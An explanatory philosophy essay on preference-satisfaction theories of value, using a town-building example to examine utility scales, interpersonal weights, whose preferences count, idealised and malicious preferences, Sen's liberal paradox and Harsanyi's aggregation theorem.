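# Whose preferences should count in a moral theory: preference-satisfaction accounts of value and the problem of unknown weights

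## What a preference-satisfaction account says, and what its weights do

A preference-satisfaction account of value is the view that an act or outcome is good to the extent that it satisfies people's preferences. This view is common in moral philosophy and welfare economics. Because people want different things, it needs some way to balance one person's preferences against another's. The usual way is to express each person's satisfaction as a number, multiply it by a weight, and add up the results. In preference utilitarianism, the best-known moral theory of this kind, the right act is the one that maximises total preference satisfaction, with everyone's preferences counted impartially.

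In symbols, the account is

W(a) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(a)

Option a is something that somebody could choose, and i is a person whose preferences count. Person i's utility function assigns each option a number, uᵢ(a), that measures how far the option satisfies i's preferences. Multiplying each person's number by their weight, wᵢ, and adding up the products over all the people gives the option's value, W(a) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(a). The best option is the one with the highest W.

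Suppose a town owns an empty building and must choose a use for it. Only two residents, Ana and Ben, have preferences about the choice.

| Use of the building | Ana's utility | Ben's utility | Total with both weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library | 10 | 1 | 11 |
| Archive | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Music hall | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Office | 0 | 1 | 1 |

With equal weights, the library beats the music hall 11 to 5. This result is much less secure than it looks because of what the numbers in the table mean.

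### Well-being, outcomes and right action

Discussions of the formula often conflate three claims. The first, about well-being, is that satisfying a person's preferences is what makes that person's life go well. The second, about outcomes, is that one state of affairs is better than another if it contains a larger weighted total of satisfaction. The third, about right action, is that people ought to do whatever brings about the best outcome. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, divides textbook utilitarianism into the same three claims, with pleasure in place of satisfaction, and notes that the classical utilitarians did little to defend adding it up across people. Jeremy Bentham, for example, told his readers to sum the good and bad tendencies of an act over everyone it affects, but never explained why.

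In *Utilitarianism and beyond* (1982), the economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Bernard Williams divide the claim about outcomes into "welfarism," the thesis that only people's welfare bears on how good a state of affairs is, and "sum-ranking," the thesis that the way to combine different people's welfare is to add it. They call the claim about right action "consequentialism."

One can accept some of these and reject the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications, since somebody could hold very elitist opinions about what makes a life good and still forbid all interference with how people live. A prioritarian, who thinks that benefits matter more when they go to the worse off, can be a welfarist without simply adding up welfare. If the prioritarian adds square roots instead, two people at levels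 9 and 4 rank above two people at 16 and 0, although the plain sums are 13 and 16. Welfarism itself has opponents. Sen and Williams imagine a man who does not want to read a certain book and wants even more strongly that a certain woman should not read it. They see no reason to give the stronger desire greater moral importance, because it concerns her reading, which is her business. As for right action, a councillor might agree that the library would be the better outcome and still think the town must open the music hall because it promised Ben that it would.

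The weights are part of the claim about how outcomes rank. A theory of well-being does not need them because it considers one life at a time, and a theory of right action uses whatever weights are already in the ranking.

### From pleasure to preference

The idea that a person's good lies in what that person wants is old, but for a long time few philosophers held it. Heathwood, in *Desire-Fulfillment Theory*, finds an early version in Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* of 1651 and perhaps the first thorough discussion in Henry Sidgwick, who did not in the end adopt it. It took root among economists in the twentieth century. A. C. Pigou still believed that welfare consisted of states of consciousness, and used desires, which money could roughly measure, as a way of getting at them. Later economists dropped the states of consciousness and kept the desires. Pleasures are hard to measure, and harder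 still to weigh between one person and another, whereas anybody can observe what people choose. (The weighing between people did not go away. It moved into the weights.)

The preference view and hedonism, on which only pleasure and pain matter in themselves, differ over what has to happen for somebody to benefit. Heathwood explains that on the standard version of the preference view, what the person wants must actually come about, but the person need not feel anything or even find out. If Ana moves abroad before the decision and never hears of it, the library still satisfies her preference. A hedonist would say that she doesn't benefit. The philosopher Robert Nozick uses this difference to argue against hedonism. He imagines an experience machine that would give its users any experiences they liked, such as those of writing a great novel, without their writing one or suspecting the illusion.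 Many people say they would refuse to plug in. The economist John Harsanyi also sides with the preference view, arguing in *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* that people want real success and real affection and would not settle for the illusion of them even if they could never tell the difference.

In practice, hedonistic and preference utilitarianism agree much of the time. In *Hedonistic vs. Preference Utilitarianism*, Tomasik (2006) guesses that his own selfish preferences match his hedonic interests about 90% of the time. He gives a monk who fasts for two weeks as an example of a case where the two differ.

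A serious objection to the well-being claim goes back to Aristotle. People want to write a great novel because they think it is a good thing to do, so it seems backwards to say that it is good because they want it. In support of the claim, Heathwood cites the thought that nobody can benefit a person by giving her things she doesn't care about and never will. I doubt that either consideration is decisive. But even someone who accepts Aristotle's point may find that a town has no better guide to what is good for Ana than her preferences.

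Harsanyi also gave preference utilitarianism its name, in an essay that Sen and Williams reprinted in an edited volume. He based it on a principle of preference autonomy, which holds that the final test of what is good or bad for a person is that person's own wants. In the 1950s he had already proved a theorem that derives a weighted sum from conditions on rational preference. R. M. Hare, whose essay appears in the same volume, reached preference utilitarianism by a different argument. On Hare's view, judging morally means asking what one would want done if one had to occupy the position of each person affected, with that person's desires in place of one's own. This requires giving equal weight to equal interests, and Hare then restated interests as desires.

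Peter Singer, whom Hare influenced, made the view familiar to a wider public. He told The Sun Magazine that the traditional concern with happiness and suffering was "a little too narrow", and that consequences are good or bad depending on whether they fulfil or thwart the preferences of any being they affect. He later became a hedonistic utilitarian. In *Twenty Questions*, he recalls that he already had doubts when he began *The Point of View of the Universe* with the philosopher Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek. He was finally persuaded by her criticism of preference utilitarianism, which drew on Sidgwick, and by her reply to the experience machine, a thought experiment that leads many people away from hedonism.

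### What a utility number means

Early in the twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto and other economists doubted that figures like Ana's 10 meant anything. Ben's choices show that he prefers the music hall to the library, but the numbers 100 and 2 would represent that preference just as well as 5 and 1 do. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published an influential answer, rediscovering Frank Ramsey's idea of looking at choices between lotteries as well as between certainties. The textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* sets out the method, which works like this for Ben.

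Ben likes the music hall best and the archive least, so we assign the hall utility 1 and the archive utility 0. Both numbers are arbitrary. We then offer him a choice between the library for certain and a lottery that yields the hall with probability p and otherwise the archive, and vary p until he is indifferent. Suppose this happens at p = 1/5. The lottery's expected utility, the average of its prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities, is 1/5 × 1 + 4/5 × 0 = 1/5, so the library also has utility 1/5. The same method gives the office utility 1/5. Multiplying all the utilities by five to clear the fractions gives Ben's column in the table.

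The method works only for people whose preferences hang together in certain ways, which the von Neumann–Morgenstern (VNM) axioms spell out:

- The person can compare any two lotteries.
- The comparisons are transitive: a person who prefers A to B and B to C prefers A to C.
- If B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some lotteries between A and C are better than B and some are worse.
- Replacing one prize in a lottery with something the person likes at least as much never makes the lottery worse.
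- Only the final odds of each prize matter, and not the number of draws it takes to reach them.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that such a utility function exists exactly when the axioms hold, and that it is unique except for its zero point and unit. If U represents somebody's preferences, so does V = αU + β, for any positive α and any β (Denti 2015, *Expected Utility*).

Temperature scales are arbitrary in the same way. Ten degrees Celsius is 50 degrees Fahrenheit and 20 is 68, so the warmer day is "twice as hot" in Celsius but not in Fahrenheit. Ratios of differences are the same on both scales. Ben's choices therefore show that the step up from library to music hall is four times the step up from archive to library, but not that the hall has utility 5. Ana's column contains even less information. She is indifferent between library and archive, and between hall and office, so her utilities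 take only two values. Any higher number paired with any lower one would represent her preferences equally well, so her 10 could be 1 or 1,000.

Harsanyi thought that VNM utilities measure how much importance people attach to things, not only their taste for gambling. He argued that a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of $1,000 must value the gain at least a thousand times as highly as he minds the loss, perhaps because he needs a deposit for a car. Sen and the economist John Weymark objected that nothing links VNM utility to amounts of well-being. Greaves replies that before decision theory the word "well-being" probably did not refer to one exact quantity, so there was nothing precise for Harsanyi to get wrong. This dispute is about the scale for a single life. As Tomasik observes, even a perfectly good utility function for each person does not provide comparisons between people.

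### Converting units and expressing importance

Multiplying Ben's numbers by three gives the library 3, the archive 0, the hall 15 and the office 3. Ben would still make the same choices, between lotteries as well as between certainties, so his preferences have not changed. But if both weights stay at 1, the music hall now beats the library by 15 to 13.

Moving Ben's zero point has no such effect. Add 100 to each of his numbers and every total rises by 100, which leaves the ranking alone, at least while the same people exist under every option. The algebra is short. Replace each uᵢ by αᵢuᵢ + βᵢ, and the total becomes

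Σ wᵢαᵢuᵢ(a) + Σ wᵢβᵢ

The second sum is the same for every option, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The first equals the sum we would get by keeping the original utilities and multiplying each weight by αᵢ. Tripling Ben's utilities therefore has the same effect as tripling his weight, so a weight has no meaning without a stated unit of utility.

It is more useful, then, to leave the weights open and ask which of them favour the library. On the original scales the library's total is 10w(Ana) + w(Ben), and the music hall's is 5w(Ben). The library is better exactly when

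10w(Ana) + w(Ben) > 5w(Ben)

which simplifies to w(Ben)/w(Ana) < 2.5. This figure of 2.5 is the break-even ratio: at 2.5 the two uses are equally good, and above it the hall is better. Only the ratio matters, because doubling both weights doubles every total. With Ben's utilities tripled, the same calculation gives a break-even ratio of 5/6. Equal weights lie below 2.5 and above 5/6, which is why they favoured the library on one scale and the hall on the other.

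The town can rule out the archive and the office without this calculation. Ben prefers the library to the archive, and Ana is indifferent between them. Ana also prefers the library to the office, while Ben is indifferent between those two. Any positive weights therefore rank the library above both, so the town needs the ratio only to decide between the library and the music hall.

A weight in this formula converts units, as an exchange rate does; Harsanyi speaks of "conversion ratios" between people's utilities. It may also express moral importance, if somebody thinks, for example, that Ben should count for more because he is poor. We can write the two parts separately as wᵢ = mᵢcᵢ, where c is the conversion and m is the importance. Suppose Ana's weight is 1 and Ben's is 3, so that the hall wins. One unit on Ben's scale may mark as strong a preference as three units on Ana's, in which case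 the two of them count equally. Or their units may already match, in which case Ben counts three times as much. The totals are identical, but we need evidence about how much Ben cares to support the first reading, and a moral argument for favouring him to support the second.

The phrase "equal weights" is therefore ambiguous. Hare's equal weight for equal interests settles the importance, m, but leaves open which interests are equal. Two impartial councillors could still disagree about the building, one giving Ben a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 3, because they convert his units differently. Harsanyi accepted that people who judge impartially will rank outcomes alike only if they agree on the facts and on the conversion ratios.

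To use the formula, the town must first decide whose preferences to count, whether to correct those preferences or take them as they are, and why it should add them up at all. Then it must ask whether any evidence could show that Ben's preference is stronger than Ana's, or whether it will have to stipulate a common scale. The town must choose even if the ratio remains unknown, and Ana and Ben may want something else by the time the building opens. Designers of machines that learn from people's preferences face the same questions, since any procedure that combines many people's answers applies some weighting, even if nobody chose it. Ana and Ben might also do better to reach an agreement than to have anyone compute a sum.

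## Deciding whose preferences count, and which of them

Leaving somebody out of the sum is the same as giving that person a weight of zero. This can matter even when no one's preferences conflict. Suppose Ben prefers the library to the archive and Ana is indifferent. If the town gives Ben no weight, the two options tie at 10. Any positive weight for Ben, however small, would break the tie in favor of the library.

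The town could also count Ben but ignore some of his preferences, such as a wish to see Ana disappointed. That gives zero weight to one of his preferences rather than to him. The town must decide whom to count before it corrects anyone's preferences, since there is no point in correcting the preferences of someone it won't count.

### Who is on the list

Under Singer's principle of equal consideration of interests, every being with interests counts, and equal interests get equal weight, whoever has them. If one being would lose more from an act than another would gain, it is better not to act, whatever species they belong to. Singer thinks that only beings that can suffer or feel pleasure have interests, so a mouse has an interest in not being tormented, while kicking a stone harms no interest. Equal consideration need not mean equal treatment. Chickens, for example, have no wish to vote,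 so denying them the vote does not frustrate any of their preferences.

The philosopher Bonnie Steinbock rejects the principle because, she argues, people have morally relevant capacities that animals lack, such as the ability to take responsibility for what they do. In the formula wᵢ = mᵢcᵢ, Singer treats the importance, m, as equal across species, and Steinbock does not. Neither position determines the conversion, c. A follower of Singer may still believe that a mouse's strongest preference is far weaker than a person's, but this claim about mice needs evidence. Animals can't tell us what they want, but Tomasik replies that a mouse in pain need not think "I wish this pain would stop" for the pain to matter to it, so he counts implicit preferences as well as stated ones.

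The dead are difficult to exclude on the standard preference view, because a person's preference can be satisfied without the person feeling or knowing anything. Hare, in *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, concludes that breaking a promise to a dying man harms the man's interests. He sees nothing imprudent in a clear-headed parent wanting above all that the children not starve after the parent's death. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, imagines an exile whose mistakes as a parent ruin his children's lives, though he never hears of it. Parfit argues that if this makes the exile's own life worse, it can't matter whether the children's lives are ruined before or after he dies, because his death only guarantees that he will never know.

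On the other side, one can say that once somebody has died there is no longer anyone for whom things could go better. Counting the dead also has a cost to the living. If Ana dies before the decision and keeps her weight, the town opens a library, although the only surviving resident with a view on the matter much prefers a music hall. (A living person's discarded preferences raise a similar problem.)

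People who will exist whatever the town does differ from present people only in when they live, and impartiality gives no reason to discount them for that, but nobody knows what they will want. When a person's existence depends on the choice, the ranking of the options can also depend on which scale is used for that person's utilities. Adding 100 to all of Ben's utilities didn't change the ranking only because Ben exists under every option. Suppose a couple would move to the town for the music hall and have a child there, Cal, who would otherwise never exist. One scale that fits Cal's preferences gives his life with the hall a utility of 3, and another that fits them equally well gives it 103. With equal weights, the hall's total is then either 8 or 108, against 11 for the library. Somebody has to decide which number to assign to never existing, and Cal's choices between possible lives don't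 reveal it.

Christoph Fehige's answer, in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People* (1998), is that a satisfied preference is exactly as good as no preference at all, and that only frustrated preferences affect the value of the world. In his words, "we have obligations to make preferrers satisfied, but no obligations to make satisfied preferrers." On this view, Cal's existence adds nothing to the case for the music hall, however well his life goes, and counts against the hall if any of his preferences go unmet.

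An example from Parfit makes this view attractive. He imagines giving somebody an addictive drug and a free lifetime supply of it. Each morning the addict wakes with an extremely strong desire for an injection and fulfils it at once, feeling no pleasure or pain. If every satisfied desire adds value, the drug is a benefit, even if the addict always regrets the addiction. Fehige can say that the satisfied cravings add nothing. Parfit instead concludes that we should count only "global" preferences, which are about one's life, or some part of it, considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is not to be an addict.

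Fehige's view also has an unwelcome consequence. If satisfied preferences add no value and frustrated ones subtract it, a world full of flourishing people who each have one unmet wish is worse than a world with nobody in it. The opposite view, that satisfied preferences do add value, implies that we should fill the universe with creatures that are easy to please. The most efficient choice would be tiny agents whose only desire is that two plus two equal four. Both results are hard to accept, and we can't choose between them by appealing to preferences alone.

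### Paperclips, consciousness and copies

Suppose an agent's only desire is for the world to contain as many paperclips as possible. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith asks what an altruist owes such an agent, and his answer depends on more than what the agent wants. If the agent is conscious and lies awake at night hoping for more paperclips, he would happily make a few for it, even if it would never find out. If the agent is a mobile factory running clever software with no inner life, he loses most of his sympathy, although the goal is the same.

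If enough conscious agents who wanted paperclips lived in distant star systems, maximising total preference satisfaction would mean building paperclip factories here instead of saving human lives. Carlsmith rejects this conclusion, even though the agents are conscious. But he accepts that an altruist who gives others only what the altruist finds worthwhile is to some extent imposing his own will on them. The same problem arises with every attempt to filter preferences.

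His reaction to the factory suggests that having preferences may not be enough and that the list should also require consciousness. But if satisfying preferences is what makes an outcome good, it is odd for something else to determine whose preferences matter. Dropping the consciousness requirement is also a problem, because people ascribe preferences very freely, often just as a convenient way to predict what something will do. They might say that a thermostat wants the room at 22.5 degrees, or that a forest fire wants to spread. Tomasik is willing to give the thermostat an extremely small weight. He would rather thwart ten million thermostats than leave one mouse shivering for 30 seconds. Tiny weights can still add up, and he considers whether microscopic physical processes might outweigh everything else because they are vastly more numerous, though he thinks their simplicity may count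 against them.

A consciousness requirement excludes the thermostats, but it looks like a value brought in from outside. Its defenders can reply that it is part of what "preference" means, because only a being with a point of view really wants anything. This reply seems reasonable, but the town still has to find out which beings have a point of view.

By 2026 the question of whose preferences count had become a practical dispute about AI systems. The AI company Anthropic, which says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, has a policy against cruelty to them. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, objects that belief in AI consciousness will lead people to press for AI rights. His objection is about the effects of that belief, so it doesn't settle whether the models' preferences should count.

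Software minds would create another problem, because their owners could copy them. Suppose Ben is such a mind and there are n identical copies of him, each with a weight of 1. The music hall's total is now 5n and the library's is 10 + n, so the hall wins when n exceeds 2.5. This is the same break-even ratio as before, because three Bens have the same effect as tripling one Ben's weight. Anyone who can make copies can therefore choose the outcome without changing what anybody wants.

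The town could let all the copies share one weight. But then an injury to one of three Bens would matter only a third as much as an injury to Ana, and after ten years apart the three might have little in common. The town could instead count only those who existed before the question came up, but that would ignore people who are now present. Fehige's view doesn't help either, because the copies' frustration counts once they exist. The library leaves each Ben 4 units short of his best option, or 12 in total, whereas the hall leaves Ana only 10 short. The best remedy may be a rule about conduct rather than weights, restricting who makes copies and why.

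### Actual, informed and idealised preferences

Once the list is fixed, the simplest policy is to take people's preferences as they are. But suppose Ben wants the music hall only because a leaflet wrongly promised weekly jazz. If he knew this, he would rank the hall just 1 unit above the library instead of 4. The break-even ratio would rise from 2.5 to 10, so Ben's preferences would need a much heavier weight to justify choosing the hall.

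In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*, Harsanyi deals with such cases by separating a person's "manifest" preferences, which show in behaviour, from their "true" ones, which they would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned as carefully as possible and were in a state of mind well suited to rational choice. He wants to include only true preferences in the sum. Hare makes a similar correction, counting what people would desire if they were fully informed and unconfused. This is appealing because it allows for mistakes while still making the person's own preferences the final standard. On this view, when we say that Ben wants something bad for him, we mean that it conflicts with what he himself wants at some deeper level.

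The drawback is that nobody can observe a true preference, and Ben may object that he knows what he wants. Tomasik uses two cases to explore how far correction might go. In the first, an artificial mind's emotional centre sends a signal that is reversed on its way to the motivational centre, so the creature seeks what torments it. Here it seems right to judge its preferences by the original signal rather than by its behaviour. In the second, most of a person's neurons would accept a kick in the knee in return for a trip to an amusement park, but the person says no. Tomasik's intuition is to respect the refusal, and he calls overriding it "neural authoritarianism".

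Full information also leaves some strange and cruel preferences in place. Parfit borrows John Rawls's example of a man who wants to spend his life counting blades of grass, and supposes the man knows he could do important work in applied mathematics instead. He then imagines someone who knows all the alternatives and most wants to spend life secretly causing as much pain as possible. Neither has made a factual error. According to Parfit, Sidgwick considered defining a person's good as what the person would want if all the consequences were foreseeable and vivid, but gave this up because he thought the desires must also be "in harmony with reason". That requirement would exclude the torturer's preference, but it judges which things are worth wanting rather than reporting what anybody wants. Harsanyi's "state of mind most conducive to rational choice" could be either a judgement or a report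 of this kind, depending on who decides which states qualify.

A further objection is that there may be no single thing that a fully informed person would want. Murphy (1999) discusses arguments by the philosophers David Sobel and Connie Rosati that threaten any theory of well-being that relies on what people would want if they knew more. One worry is that some ways of life can be known only by living them, and living one changes how you see the others. If Ben spent a year going to concerts and then a year reading, he might rank the hall 12 units above the library. If he did the reading first, the gap might be only 1 unit, even though he would know the same facts. With equal weights, the town should build the hall if Ben started with concerts and the library if he started with books, so choosing the order of his education has the same effect as choosing his weight.

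Murphy notes that a defender of the desire theory might deny that the theory needs to appeal to better information. Tomasik finds it troubling that different procedures for correcting preferences could lead to very different results, but he would still choose a plausible procedure over none. His view is easy to accept when someone has simply misread a leaflet, but much harder to accept when the procedure would profoundly change the person.

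In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky applies idealisation to humanity as a whole. He proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more the people they wished they were, and had grown up further together. He anticipates that this extrapolation could have many endpoints. The AI should act where people's extrapolated wishes agree, and be slower to act where the extrapolation becomes unpredictable, which he calls "spread", or contradicts itself, which he calls "muddle".

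Extrapolating people's preferences makes the weights unnecessary only where people come to agree, since every weighting then gives the same answer. Ana and Ben might both come to see that the town needs a fire station, but there is no obvious reason why learning more would make Ana love music or Ben love books. Carlsmith assumes that a human being and the paperclip agent would still want different things however long they reflected. Extrapolation also can't determine whose preferences count, because we have to decide whose preferences to extrapolate before we begin.

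### Ill will

Sen compares two societies to show what is at stake in preferences about other people. In one, the government taxes a rich man to help a poor one. In the other, it lets the poor man torture the rich one, and the poor man enjoys it. Sen stipulates that each man has the same utility in both societies, so a theory that ranks societies only by utility must rank these two equally.

Harsanyi avoids this by excluding antisocial preferences, including sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if they survive full information. He argues that people's moral claims on one another rest on goodwill, and that goodwill toward one person cannot oblige anyone to help that person hurt somebody else. A malicious person stays in the moral community, "but not with his whole personality." In the town example, if 2 of the 4 units by which Ben prefers the hall to the library come from wanting Ana to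 lose, excluding them raises the break-even ratio from 2.5 to 5.

Goodwill is not one of Ben's preferences, so the filter brings in another value. Carlsmith asks who decided that sadists don't count, if not "our will". The political theorist Robert Goodin, whom the legal scholar Chang (2000) quotes, gives the best reply. He thinks such filters can follow from the reasons for adding up preferences in the first place. If the town adds up preferences out of equal concern for its residents, it has already accepted a value that malice violates. This reply works only for people who add up preferences for that reason. Someone who thinks preferences are all there is to value has no reason to treat Ben's spite differently from his love of music.

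Hare, by contrast, counts every preference. His hard case is the fanatic, a Nazi whose desire to be rid of Jews is intense enough to outweigh the suffering this would cause. Hare accepts that his theory says the desire ought then to be satisfied, but he denies that such a person exists. He argues that sadists' victims normally suffer more than the sadists gain, that sadists can often find substitute pleasures, and that indulging them has enormous side effects. He says our horror at the conclusion comes from principles we learned for ordinary life, which are no guide to far-fetched cases.

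Chang answers that the example needs only enough people, not fantastically intense preferences. Let each of N fanatics gain g from a persecution, and let each of V victims lose L. The persecution raises the total whenever Ng > VL, and for any g above zero some N is large enough. Harsanyi had already made the same point against Hare in 1988. Discounting malicious preferences fails for the same reason. If the town multiplies them by 1/100, a hundred times as many fanatics restore the result. Only a weight of zero rules it out for every N. Chang adds more ordinary cases, such as a close decision on segregation or immigration that racist preferences might tip. Hare's reply is weak here, because these cases do arise.

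### Other people's lives

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin would exclude much more than malice. He would count personal preferences, which are for one's own enjoyment of goods and opportunities, but not external preferences, which are about what other people get. Chang cites Dworkin's example of a white applicant to a law school that excludes black students. The applicant might favour segregation because it improves their own chances, or out of contempt for black people. Dworkin would exclude the preference only in the second case, where it is external.

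Dworkin argues that counting external preferences would be a form of double counting. Suppose Ana has a friend who will never use the building but wants her to have the library. If the friend's wish counts, Ana's interest gets support that Ben's doesn't, and Ben's chances come to depend on how well other people like him. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that leaving the wish out is "undercounting", since the friend then has less say than everyone else. Chang partly agrees with Hart, arguing that counting the wish looks like double counting only to someone who has already decided that it shouldn't count. Dworkin later said that the phrase "double counting" summarized his argument and was not the argument itself.

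Dworkin's fuller argument concerns political preferences. A utilitarian believes that everybody's preferences deserve equal weight, while a Nazi wants some people's preferences to count for less. Dworkin thinks that the utilitarian can't be neutral about a theory that contradicts utilitarianism. Chang points out that this would also exclude the political preferences of people who hold decent theories, such as followers of Rawls. There is also no strict contradiction in thinking somebody's politics false and still counting that person's political preferences. It is only awkward, since popularity can then lead the utilitarian to carry out policies he considers mistaken.

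Chang prefers to exclude preferences that rest on unequal concern for others, because impartiality was the reason for weighing people equally. Harsanyi eventually accepted the exclusion of all external preferences, including kind ones. Excluding external preferences has the technical advantage of preventing circular cases in which every resident wants only whatever gets the highest total, which would leave nothing to total.

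Counting only people's preferences about their own lives leaves out most of what they do out of love. Carlsmith imagines that Sally wants pleasure for herself, and that Bob also mostly wants pleasure for Sally. An altruist can give each of them 5 units of pleasure, or give 9 to Sally and none to Bob. An altruist who counts only what each personally enjoys will choose the first option, for 10 units rather than 9, and annoy them both. The line between preferences about one's own life and preferences about other people's is also uncertain, and the Penguin Dictionary of Philosophy's *Preference* mentions doubts about whether anyone can draw it clearly. Dworkin would even disregard the preference of an ascetic who consumes little so that others can have more. Chang thinks this goes too far, because a planner who followed Dworkin would have to push the ascetic to consume more than the ascetic wants.

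### Sen's liberal paradox

Sally and Bob's annoyance is an instance of a more general conflict. In *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal*, Sen (1970) proved that respecting people's control over their own affairs can clash with giving them what they all want. His example has two men, whom Econlib calls Mr. Prude and Mr. Lewd, and a copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*. Prude would like nobody to read it, but would rather read it himself than let Lewd enjoy it. Lewd would most like Prude to read it, but would rather read it himself than see it go unread. Sen needs only these rankings, and the utilities below are one set of numbers that fits them.

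| Who reads the book | Prude's utility | Lewd's utility | Total with both weights at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Prude | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Lewd | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Sen shows that no method of ranking options for society can meet three conditions at once. It must work whatever people prefer. If everybody prefers one option to another, it must rank that option higher, which is part of the Pareto condition. And it must give each person the final say over at least one private matter, which Sen calls liberalism. Prude has the final say between reading the book himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers nobody, so "nobody" ranks above "Prude". Lewd has the final say between reading it himself and nobody reading it, and he prefers to read it, so "Lewd" ranks above "nobody". Both men prefer Prude's reading it to Lewd's reading it, so "Prude" ranks above "Lewd". The three rankings form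 a circle, so whichever option society picks, another ranks above it.

A weighted sum never ranks outcomes in a cycle, because each outcome's total is a number and one total must be at least as high as the others. But it avoids cycles by giving up liberalism. With equal weights, Prude should read the book, though he would never choose to. If Prude's weight is more than three times Lewd's, nobody should read it, though Lewd would like to. If each man decided for himself, Prude would leave the book alone and Lewd would read it. That is the only outcome that no pair of positive weights can select, because both men prefer another.

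Dworkin's filter reverses this. Suppose that, leaving aside what the other man does, Prude loses 1 unit by reading the book and Lewd gains 1. The totals are then 0 if nobody reads it, −1 if Prude does and 1 if Lewd does, so Lewd reads it. This outcome respects liberalism, but both men would have preferred Prude to read the book. The filter protects private choices by ignoring people's preferences about other people's lives, even when, as here, nobody benefits.

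Chang suggests avoiding the choice between these losses by letting people waive their rights. Prude may refuse to read the book and Lewd may insist on reading it, but they may also agree that Prude will read it. This seems right as a matter of liberty, but it isn't a rule for setting weights, because the outcome depends on what they agree to and not on a total of weighted preferences.

### Remote matters

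Some preferences have so little to do with the holder's own life that satisfying them seems unlikely to benefit the holder. Parfit imagines meeting a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease and strongly wanting the stranger to recover. The stranger does recover, but they never meet again and Parfit never hears of it. If satisfying any desire benefits the person who has it, the recovery makes Parfit's life go better, which he finds implausible. He turns to what he calls the Success Theory, which counts only preferences about one's own life.

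The boundary depends on what a person has been trying to do. Parfit says that if an avalanche kills an exile's child, this is not bad for the exile, however much the exile wanted the child to flourish. But if the child fails because of how the exile raised it, that is bad for the exile, who strongly wanted to be a successful parent. By the same test, if Ana campaigned for the library for years before moving abroad for good, the town's decision still affects how successful her life is, but it doesn't if she only thinks that towns ought to have libraries.

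*Desire Satisfactionism and the Problem of Irrelevant Desires* defends the simpler theory, on which every desire counts, against examples like the stranger. Restricting which desires count does have a drawback. Carlsmith says that if somebody offered him either a luxury cruise or a 5% better chance that humanity one day creates a utopia he would never see, he would want the better chance, and would be angry to get the cruise. The Success Theory would exclude the preference he cares about most because of a view about what a life is and what can benefit it, and that view doesn't come from his preferences.

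Parfit's stranger, however, is a counterexample to the claim that satisfying a person's preference always makes that person better off. Someone who thinks that outcomes are better when they satisfy more preferences can agree with Parfit that the person with the wish gains nothing when it comes true, and still count the wish. If the town cares only about what is good for its residents, it should ignore Ana's general opinion of libraries once she has left. If it cares about satisfying preferences as such, it should still count her opinion, and it has no obvious reason to leave out anyone else in the world who has a view about the building.

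## Why a weighted sum, and why the proof does not supply the weights

Once a town has settled whose preferences count, it could still combine them by some rule other than adding. It could judge each use of the building by how the worse-off resident fares, for instance, or give extra credit for treating Ana and Ben alike. Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that every alternative to a weighted sum breaks at least one of three modest-looking conditions. This result, his aggregation theorem, is the best-known argument for the formula W(a) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(a). (He had a second argument, about an impartial observer with an equal chance of being anyone.)

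### The theorem

The conditions apply to lotteries over the options as well as to the options themselves, and everybody agrees on the probabilities.

- Each person's preferences satisfy the VNM axioms.
- The moral ranking, which orders lotteries from better to worse overall, satisfies them too.
- The Pareto condition holds. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, they are equally good. If someone prefers one and nobody prefers the other, the first is better.

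The second condition gives the moral ranking a utility function of its own, W, with an arbitrary zero point and unit. According to the theorem, W must have the form

W(a) = Σ wᵢuᵢ(a) + b

The constant b is the same for every option, so it never affects a comparison.

Harsanyi called his philosophical assumptions "almost trivial" (quoted in Mongin 1994, *Harsanyi's Aggregation Theorem*). He saw the Pareto condition as a form of individualism, which excludes any interests of a state over and above those of its citizens.

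### The proof

We write each option as a list of utilities, Ana's first and then Ben's. The library is (10, 1), the archive (10, 0), the music hall (0, 5) and the office (0, 1). A lottery's VNM utility is the average of its prizes' utilities, so a coin toss between the library and the music hall has the list (5, 3).

The moral ranking depends only on these lists. Suppose one lottery gives an 80% chance of the library and a 20% chance of the office, while another gives an 80% chance of the archive and a 20% chance of the hall. They have no use of the building in common, but both have the list (8, 1). Ana and Ben are therefore both indifferent between them, so by the Pareto condition the two lotteries are equally good. The same reasoning applies to any two lotteries with the same list. The building's beauty or history can therefore affect its moral value only by affecting someone's utility.

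It remains to show that W adds the entries in the list. Let the town have a fifth option, leaving the building empty, with the list (0, 0), and set W(empty) at 0. Now compare two coin tosses. The first gives the library on heads and an empty building on tails. The second gives the archive on heads and the office on tails. Both have the list (5, 0.5), so they are equally good. Since the moral ranking satisfies the VNM axioms, the value of each toss is the average of the values of its prizes:

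½W(library) + ½W(empty) = ½W(archive) + ½W(office)

Since W(empty) = 0, this becomes W(library) = W(archive) + W(office). The archive gives utility only to Ana and the office only to Ben, so the library's value splits into a part for each of them.

Each part is also proportional to the person's utility. A one-in-five chance of the hall, with an empty building otherwise, has the list (0, 1). The office has the same list, so it is worth a fifth as much as the hall. In general, an option that gives Ben u units and Ana none is worth u times a fixed number, w(Ben). The same argument for Ana gives w(Ana). The library is therefore worth 10w(Ana) + w(Ben) and the hall 5w(Ben), as in the formula. With more people, the lists are longer but the argument is the same.

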